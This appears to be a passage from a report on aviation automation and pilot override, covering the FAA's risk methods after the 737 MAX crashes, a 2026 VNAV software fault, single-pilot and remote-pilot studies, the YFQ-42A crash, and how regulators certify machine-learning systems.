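The National Academies committee's criticism of the method applies closely to the MAX, though the committee did not judge the MAX estimate. *Re the NAS report*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes the committee's statement that it was unable to comment on that analysis.

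The committee found no mechanism in TARAM for properly assessing how reliable crews are in different circumstances. When FAA analysts lacked data on how often a failure would lead to an accident, they mostly relied on engineering judgement. They had no guidance on uncertainty, and the FAA had only one recognised expert in TARAM. Some analysts varied one input at a time to see how the result changed, but this does not show what happens if several inputs are wrong at once.

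The National Academies point to human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry and NASA use. Analysts break a response into small tasks, estimate how often people fail at each one (ideally from simulator data), adjust for conditions such as stress and fatigue, and combine the results. As an invented example, suppose a crew has to notice a runaway, identify it and move the right switches, and fails at each step one time in 100. About 3% of crews would fail overall. If stall warnings and a heavy column raise the failure rate at each step to 5%, about 14% would fail. The method requires analysts to consider what else is happening in the cockpit, which Boeing's simulations of MCAS had left out.

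The older methods of this kind handle fast-changing situations poorly, and such situations are common in flight. The methods also need data, so one of the committee's 13 recommendations was a broad effort to measure how flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform. Another was to draw on the fault trees and other safety analysis from certification. When the committee wrote, TARAM did not refer to those fault trees, so engineers could study a fault in service without revisiting the assumptions under which it had passed certification.

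The US Transportation Department's inspector general found similar gaps. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old and that measurable data on human factors was lacking. The review also found that the FAA had waited to ground the MAX in 2019 because it wanted more detailed data, and had not overruled its own staff. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations.

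Better estimates might not have changed the FAA's decision in November 2018, when it had only days to choose. But the fleet kept flying for four months, during which the FAA or Boeing could have tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false angle-of-attack reading, all the alerts it causes and the new procedure. Twenty crews would have been enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 2.

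### The vertical navigation fault

The flight management computer stores an aircraft's planned route and works out the path along it. On the 737, the computer's vertical navigation function, VNAV, guides the autopilot so that the aircraft reaches each point on the route at the planned altitude. In software versions 14 and 14.1 for the 737 MAX, VNAV can disengage after a go-around, in which the crew abandon a landing and climb away.

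CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a fault that can occur only when the crew misses a precision approach with the autopilot on and then changes the programmed route. Vertical navigation (VNAV) may then disconnect and leave the autopilot in a simpler mode of pitch control. Boeing says the autopilot keeps working and all pilots are trained to land without VNAV, although some news reports described pilots switching to manual control.

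The fault took a long time to reach other airlines and the FAA's review board:

- **November 2024:** the Canadian airline WestJet tells Boeing about it.
- **February 2025:** Boeing decides that it is not a safety issue.
- **Early to mid-2026:** more information from airlines leads Boeing to set up a formal safety review.
- **August 2026:** Boeing informs all 737 operators.
- **Late September 2026:** the FAA holds up certification of the 737 MAX 10, the largest MAX, while it reviews the fault.
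- **2 October 2026:** an FAA review board finds no safety concern.
- **20 October 2026:** the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

The board's two reasons were that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). The FAA chose to publish a non-binding bulletin drawing attention to Boeing's guidance rather than order any action, and said it would reconsider if new information emerged.

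In its first bulletin, Boeing promised updated guidance for pilots in November 2026 and corrected software sometime in 2028. Boeing said it was trying to deliver both sooner, but in mid-October UA.News' *FAA may certify Boeing 737 MAX 10 despite software glitch* still gave 2028 as the expected date for the software.

### The airlines' objection

Airlines objected to the added workload. After a go-around, pilots are flying low near an airport, talking to controllers and setting up another approach. "Are you introducing distractions at the worst possible moment?" an airline source asked CBS News. Southwest and United told Boeing they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software.

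US airlines already had other reasons to avoid version 14. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that they had stayed for years with a version almost a decade old because the newer ones had numerous glitches. Airlines can still choose the older version 13 for the MAX 8 and 9. The MAX 7 and 10 use only version 14, so airlines that want those aircraft have to accept the fault or wait.

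The FAA and the airlines could both be right. Certification allows failures that mean significantly more work for the crew if they are rare enough, so a fault can be acceptable to the FAA even if no airline wants it. But the FAA has not said how often it expects this fault to occur.

The board's claim about clear indications is harder to accept without evidence. The Boeing 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed such changes of mode, and the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not act on one. Even an unambiguous display can go unnoticed. The pilots here are somewhat better placed to notice, because they have just changed the route and have a reason to check what the autopilot does next. A few simulator sessions with busy crews who did not expect the fault would be a better basis for the claim.

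### When is it reasonable to rely on the pilot?

| | MCAS, November 2018 | VNAV, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Software repeatedly moves the stabiliser nose-down | Autopilot stops following the planned vertical path |
| Time available | About 10 seconds in the FAA's estimate | Usually much longer, less near high ground |
| Indication | Several alerts, none identifying the trim | Clear, according to the FAA |
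| What the crew must do | Recognise an unfamiliar runaway, trim back and cut out the motor | Choose another mode or fly by hand, as they often practise |
| Result of a late response | Possible loss of the aircraft | Aircraft at the wrong height, more work |

The difference in severity matters most. If one crew in ten mishandles the loss of VNAV, the usual result is an untidy approach or another go-around, whereas the same rate of mishandling with MCAS causes crashes.

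The pilot's response is also less critical when there is more time. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 700 feet per minute when VNAV drops out, and it fails to level off as planned. A crew that takes 43 seconds to respond would be 500 feet too low. That is about how long the airline pilots in the A320 simulator took to deal with their silent airspeed failure. Over flat country with the runway some miles ahead, the crew can climb back. Among mountains, 500 feet might be most of the margin, although the terrain warning would still be working. The FAA's conclusion seems right for most approaches, but the bulletin to pilots should cover the exceptions.

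The A320 upset in 2025 was over too quickly for any procedure to help, so regulators were right not to rely on one.

The three cases suggest that relying on the pilot is reasonable if the aircraft stays under control for as long as the slowest crews take to notice the fault, crews already practise the response, and a crew that gets it wrong has time to try again. The VNAV fault probably meets these conditions. MCAS met none of them, and an authority applying this test in November 2018 could have seen this without an exact figure for pilot reliability.

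Authorities should also limit how long they rely on pilots, because the longer they do, the more flights there are on which the fault may appear. The FAA expected crews to need the MCAS procedure for eight months. Crews may have to work around the VNAV fault until 2028, more than three years after WestJet reported it.

Some of the alerts that confused the MAX crews will remain even longer. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, MAX aircraft already in service must have both a system that deals with false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings by October 2029. That deadline is 11 years after Lion Air 610, and until then a crew with one bad sensor may still have to fly with the stick shaker running.

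## Does human override work with one pilot, a remote pilot or machine learning?

Airliner certification developed around two pilots in the cockpit and software that people wrote line by line. Companies now want to change both. A pilot flying alone has no colleague who might notice a fault or a mistake. A pilot on the ground can't feel the aircraft move, and every command reaches it after a delay. A machine-learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions, so it is harder for a pilot to tell when the software is wrong or why.

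### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly parts of the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen examined for EASA whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). Each one-pilot segment would last two to two and a half hours with the autopilot on, and the lone pilot would wake the other if something went wrong.

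Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, or grogginess, can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the autopilot malfunctions and the aircraft's speed or attitude starts to change, a lone pilot has to respond at once, perhaps while several other alerts sound, with nobody to question a wrong diagnosis. Rutten and colleagues concluded that matching the safety of two pilots would require a system or procedure to cross-check the pilot, and that current technology cannot do this for every task.

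On Lufthansa flight 1829, a pilot had to hold the stick back for almost an hour while the crew and technicians worked out which units to switch off. A pilot alone at the controls would have had to do both jobs until the other pilot was fit to help.

### What nine crews did

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested the idea with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the first officer flew alone. In one, a passenger fell ill and the passenger's condition kept changing. In the other, a hydraulic system failed over the North Atlantic, and a second failed as the captain returned to the seat. The captain came back about two minutes after the first officer called, but was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate recovery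 from sleep.

The first officers rated their mental workload while alone on a scale from 0 to 10, with a median of 4.0 for the sick passenger and 7.9 for the hydraulic failure. For the hydraulic failure, the spread is more informative than the median, because two of the nine officers gave it a 10 and two gave it a 0.

One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another caution. The first officer blamed the high workload. Another overlooked that Lisbon airport was closed and diverted there with the sick passenger, and found the mistake when the crew later went through the decision together. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and four of those crews then changed the destination. One first officer instead kept flying towards Iceland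 so that the captain could take part in the decision, but this took the aircraft further from the British airports.

Captains found it hard to sit and watch, and in six of the nine hydraulic failures they started helping before the 15 minutes were up. The workload ratings may therefore be lower than if everyone had followed the procedure.

The test conditions also made override easier. The captains had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar, so none was really groggy. The aircraft clearly indicated both hydraulic failures and supplied the checklists, and the autopilot kept working. Several crews said that a less clear failure, such as unreliable airspeed, might be much harder to diagnose.

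The final risk report also summarises a separate A320 simulator experiment on fatigue. During the one-pilot segment, 80% of the crews experienced high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment showed no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted segment, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

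If the lone pilot falls asleep or becomes ill, no one can override the software until somebody notices. Detection can be slow even with two pilots. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, it took 90 seconds on average and up to four minutes. The EASA project found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

### Manufacturers, unions and EASA

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. They told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor the lone pilot for incapacitation, but did not explain how. They also gave no details of the systems that would help crews brief each other, so the researchers could not judge how well the monitoring or the briefing systems would work.

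Pilot unions oppose the plan. In *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, the European Cockpit Association argues that cockpit automation is not mature enough for one pilot to fly without compromising safety. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, called the study a validation of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since using fewer pilots would make long flights cheaper and eliminate some pilots' jobs.

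In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It plans to focus on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and to consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial with two pilots.

This finding reflects missing evidence and does not show that having one pilot in the cruise is dangerous. In Kramer and colleagues' Boeing 737 trials, crews with a pilot absent also landed safely, though the hydraulic failure they faced, too, came with clear warnings. EASA's order of work seems right, because a system that monitors pilots for drowsiness can build a service record while a second pilot is still there to catch what it misses.

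### A pilot on the ground

A remote pilot sees the aircraft's response late, and the aircraft receives the pilot's command late. Both delays add to the time a successful override takes.

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel from the aircraft to the ground. Video compression and processing add to the delay. If the total is 0.75 seconds each way, the round trip takes 1.5 seconds.

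In Beringer and Harris's light-aircraft simulator, the median pilot first responded to a violent roll after 3.1 seconds. That simulator did not move, so its pilots already lacked motion cues. If feeling the roll would have saved a second, an aircraft that starts with its wings level and rolls at 15 degrees per second reaches these angles before the pilot's response arrives:

| Pilot | Response reaches the aircraft after | Bank |
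|---|---|---|
| On board, feels the roll | 2.1 s | 32° |
| On board, feels nothing | 3.1 s | 47° |
| On the ground | 4.6 s | 69° |

The delays are illustrative, but in this case they take the aircraft past the 60 degrees that the FAA allows in autopilot tests.

The link delay hardly matters for slow faults. The airline pilots who faced a silent airspeed failure in the A320 simulator took 43 seconds to deal with it, and another 1.5 seconds would have made little difference. But the cues a remote pilot misses could matter a great deal. One crew in Chandra and colleagues' incident reports felt unusual vibration from an engine while its temperature was still within limits, and a remote pilot would have had only the temperature.

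Delay also makes it harder to steady an aircraft by hand. If the nose swings up and down once every two seconds, a correction that arrives one second late pushes it the way it is already going. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014) reports the loss of a QF-4, a remotely piloted jet, eight seconds after take-off in Florida in July 2013. A defective unit sent false pitch data to the autopilot, and the nose pitched rapidly up and down. The remote pilot followed the correct emergency checklist but could not stabilise the aircraft. The investigators blamed the defective unit, not the link, but the pilot had at most eight seconds to respond, which left little room for delay.

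When the link drops out completely, the software must fly the aircraft and later return control to the pilot. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes how this handover went wrong on an MQ-9 drone in 2023. After the link failed during a landing, the software applied full power and took off again. Six seconds after lift-off, the link returned and control automatically reverted to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. This cut the engine to idle, and the drone stalled four seconds later. The pilot pushed the throttle forward 11 seconds after regaining control, but also pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse. The automatic go-around had been working, and the accident might not have happened if the software had kept control until the pilot accepted it.

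### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. General Atomics builds this uncrewed fighter jet for the US Air Force, which wants such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Both affect how far the control surfaces must move. If the centre of gravity is further back, for example, the same elevator movement raises or lowers the nose more sharply, so an autopilot with the wrong figure may correct too much or too little.

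In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), company president David Alexander traces the crash to a new, high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. General Atomics reports more than 9 million flight hours for its Predator line of drones, but those hours are little evidence of how reliable this new autopilot was.

When General Atomics and the Air Force announced the cause, they did not say what the flight's supervisors saw, whether they tried to intervene or how many seconds they had. The way the aircraft works suggests they could have done very little. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) says it can take off at the push of a button and describes a flight test in which it autonomously carried out commands from an operator on the ground. If the supervisors in April could only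 send commands of this kind, the faulty autopilot would have carried those out too. If they could bypass the autopilot, they would still have had to recognise the fault and steady an unfamiliar jet close to the ground.

Their best chance to catch the fault was probably before take-off, if the ground station displayed the autopilot's weight and balance figures and somebody could compare them with an independent calculation. A run-time monitor could make the same comparison and block take-off if the figures didn't match.

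*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the software for basic flying. Other companies supply the separate "AI pilot", which chooses manoeuvres, so the crash is not evidence against AI pilots. General Atomics changed the autopilot software after a joint review with the Air Force, and announced on 21 May that flights had resumed.

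### When non-pilots flew better

Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, provide evidence for relying less on the pilot's skill. In research for the FAA, they simulated a remotely piloted electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Three instrument-rated pilots with no experience of such aircraft used displays like those in modern light aircraft and controls similar to an F-35B's. Three people who had only flown as passengers used a much more automated system, in which they steered the aircraft's path directly and the software dealt with failures.

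Pilots and non-pilots flew the same route with the same failures, and the non-pilots flew more safely and more precisely. In one failure, the battery cooling stopped. The pilots had to understand the warning and land within a few minutes, a limit the researchers had set so that a pilot who responded wrongly would probably not reach the landing site. On the non-pilots' system, the software chose an emergency route and landed by itself.

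Each group had three people and used a different control system, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the automation. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, because if the software reliably handles a failure, an untrained person can't make it worse by choosing the wrong checklist.

The automation in the trial worked, so the trial does not show that non-pilots can override faulty automation. All three pilots got the weight and balance calculation wrong when they did it by hand, while the more automated system simulated an aircraft that weighed itself and blocked take-off if the load was out of limits. This is clearly better than relying on a wrong hand calculation, as long as the software's own figures are right, but the YFQ-42A's autopilot got its figures wrong.

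Martos and Duerksen still want a person to look at the landing area, directly or through a camera, and approve every landing at a height of about 50 feet, because maps and sensors may miss an obstacle. This is much easier than recovering from a fault, since the person only has to judge whether the ground is clear.

### Why tracing and coverage reveal little about a trained network

Suppose a neural network, a common form of machine learning, finds the runway in camera images. Its short program multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored numbers, adds up the results, replaces negative totals with zero and repeats this through several layers. During training, a computer adjusts the stored numbers, often millions of them, until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of images.

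Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. With machine learning, they could trace "find the runway from three miles away" to the program, but the same program might recognise ships if training had given it different numbers. No single number corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check.

Structural coverage is just as uninformative. A single image runs almost every line of the program. The main decision in the code is whether a total is negative, and two cases cover it. But if 1,000 units in the network each make this decision, their results can in principle combine in 2^1000 ways, a number with 302 digits. Full coverage of the code is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next image.

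The fault may also lie in the training data. If the images include no snow-covered runways, the network may fail on such runways, much as ordinary software fails on a case missing from its requirements. Testing with images from the same collection will not reveal the gap.

Testing with more images helps, but not enough for a critical function. If the network gets 10,000 independent images right, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 3,300 similar images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,300 in five and a half minutes. Consecutive images resemble each other, so real errors would come in clusters, but the failure rate that testers could rule out is still far above one failure in a billion hours.

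Machine learning mainly makes faults harder for a pilot to detect and diagnose, and doesn't change the pilot's ability to disconnect the system. A neural network can give the wrong position for a runway without any sign of trouble, and the pilot can't work out why from the numbers stored in it. If the network is nearly always right, the pilot is also likely to become complacent.

### What regulators ask for instead

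In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The distinction matters for testing because a system that keeps learning may no longer be the version engineers tested. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning goes into more detail about the evidence. In outline, a developer should:

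1. define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, lighting and types of runway
2. show that the training and test data are accurate and represent those conditions
3. measure performance on data the network has not seen, and check that small changes in the input do not cause large errors
4. confirm that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one that engineers trained
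5. give users the explanations they need, monitor the system in operation and reduce the remaining risk by other means

This approach moves much of the checking from the code to the data. It would catch the missing snow if somebody listed snow among the operating conditions, so it still depends on people thinking of the right cases. Developers can also add run-time assurance for critical functions.

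The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying such systems. It was still a draft in 2025. Until regulators accept a standard, a manufacturer has to agree with them case by case on what evidence is enough.

According to The Air Current, EASA assumes in its AI roadmap that automation will progress steadily towards fully autonomous airliners sometime after 2050. The FAA does not assume this, and does not regard full autonomy as the right goal in every case.

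### Who is responsible, and when may a designer rely on the pilot?

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) covers all kinds of automation and aircraft, including those with remote pilots. It classifies individual tasks instead of whole aircraft, because an aircraft may need close supervision for one task and none for another.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
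|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

A designer may count on the pilot to notice and correct a fault in supervised automation. With alternative automation, the pilot can take over but has no duty to watch, so the designer can't reasonably assume a quick response. Autonomous automation has to handle every condition because nobody can intervene.

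The manufacturer is responsible for making the system safe, given how it should expect pilots to perform and behave. The pilot is responsible for conducting the flight safely with that system, and the airline or other operator is responsible for supporting the pilot. If part of the system is on the ground, such as a remote pilot's control station, one company must still take responsibility for the whole system.

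Applying these categories to MCAS would have exposed a contradiction. Boeing's safety assessment treated the system as supervised, because pilots were supposed to notice and correct a wrong movement, but Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

The framework sets out principles and terms, but no binding requirements or response times. Its supervised category includes both a fault that leaves the pilot a minute to respond and one that leaves four seconds. The FAA also acknowledges in the framework that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. Those methods supported the ratings of aircraft now in service.

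In July 2026, the standards body ASTM International issued F3758-26, *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems*, which describes how to analyse a design's division of functions between pilot and aircraft. Engineers can use it to check whether a pilot or system has enough authority to carry out its assigned responsibilities. For the YFQ-42A, they could have asked whether the person supervising a take-off had any means of correcting the autopilot. The guide does not cover the security of command links or recommend which tasks to automate, and following it does not prove compliance with any regulation.

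Its methods assume that one pilot commands one aircraft, but some companies want one person to supervise many. Moray's point about cockpit displays then applies to whole aircraft. A remote pilot who checks each aircraft in turn will miss some fast, silent faults, however well they divide their attention, and the link delay leaves less time to correct the faults they do see.
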